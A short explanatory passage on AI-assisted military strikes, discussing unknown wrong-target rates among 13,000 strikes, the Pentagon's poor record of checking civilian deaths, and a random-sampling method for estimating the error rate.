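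Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target. If 1% did, that would be 130 strikes, and if 0.1% did, it would be 13. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. The Pentagon's record on this is poor. According to Tech Policy Press, when reporters and researchers asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024 from strikes that had reportedly used AI, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

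The Pentagon could check the error rate without investigating every strike. If it investigated 299 of the 13,000 at random, about 2%, and found that none had hit the wrong target, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. The sample would come from the war itself rather than from trials on a test range.
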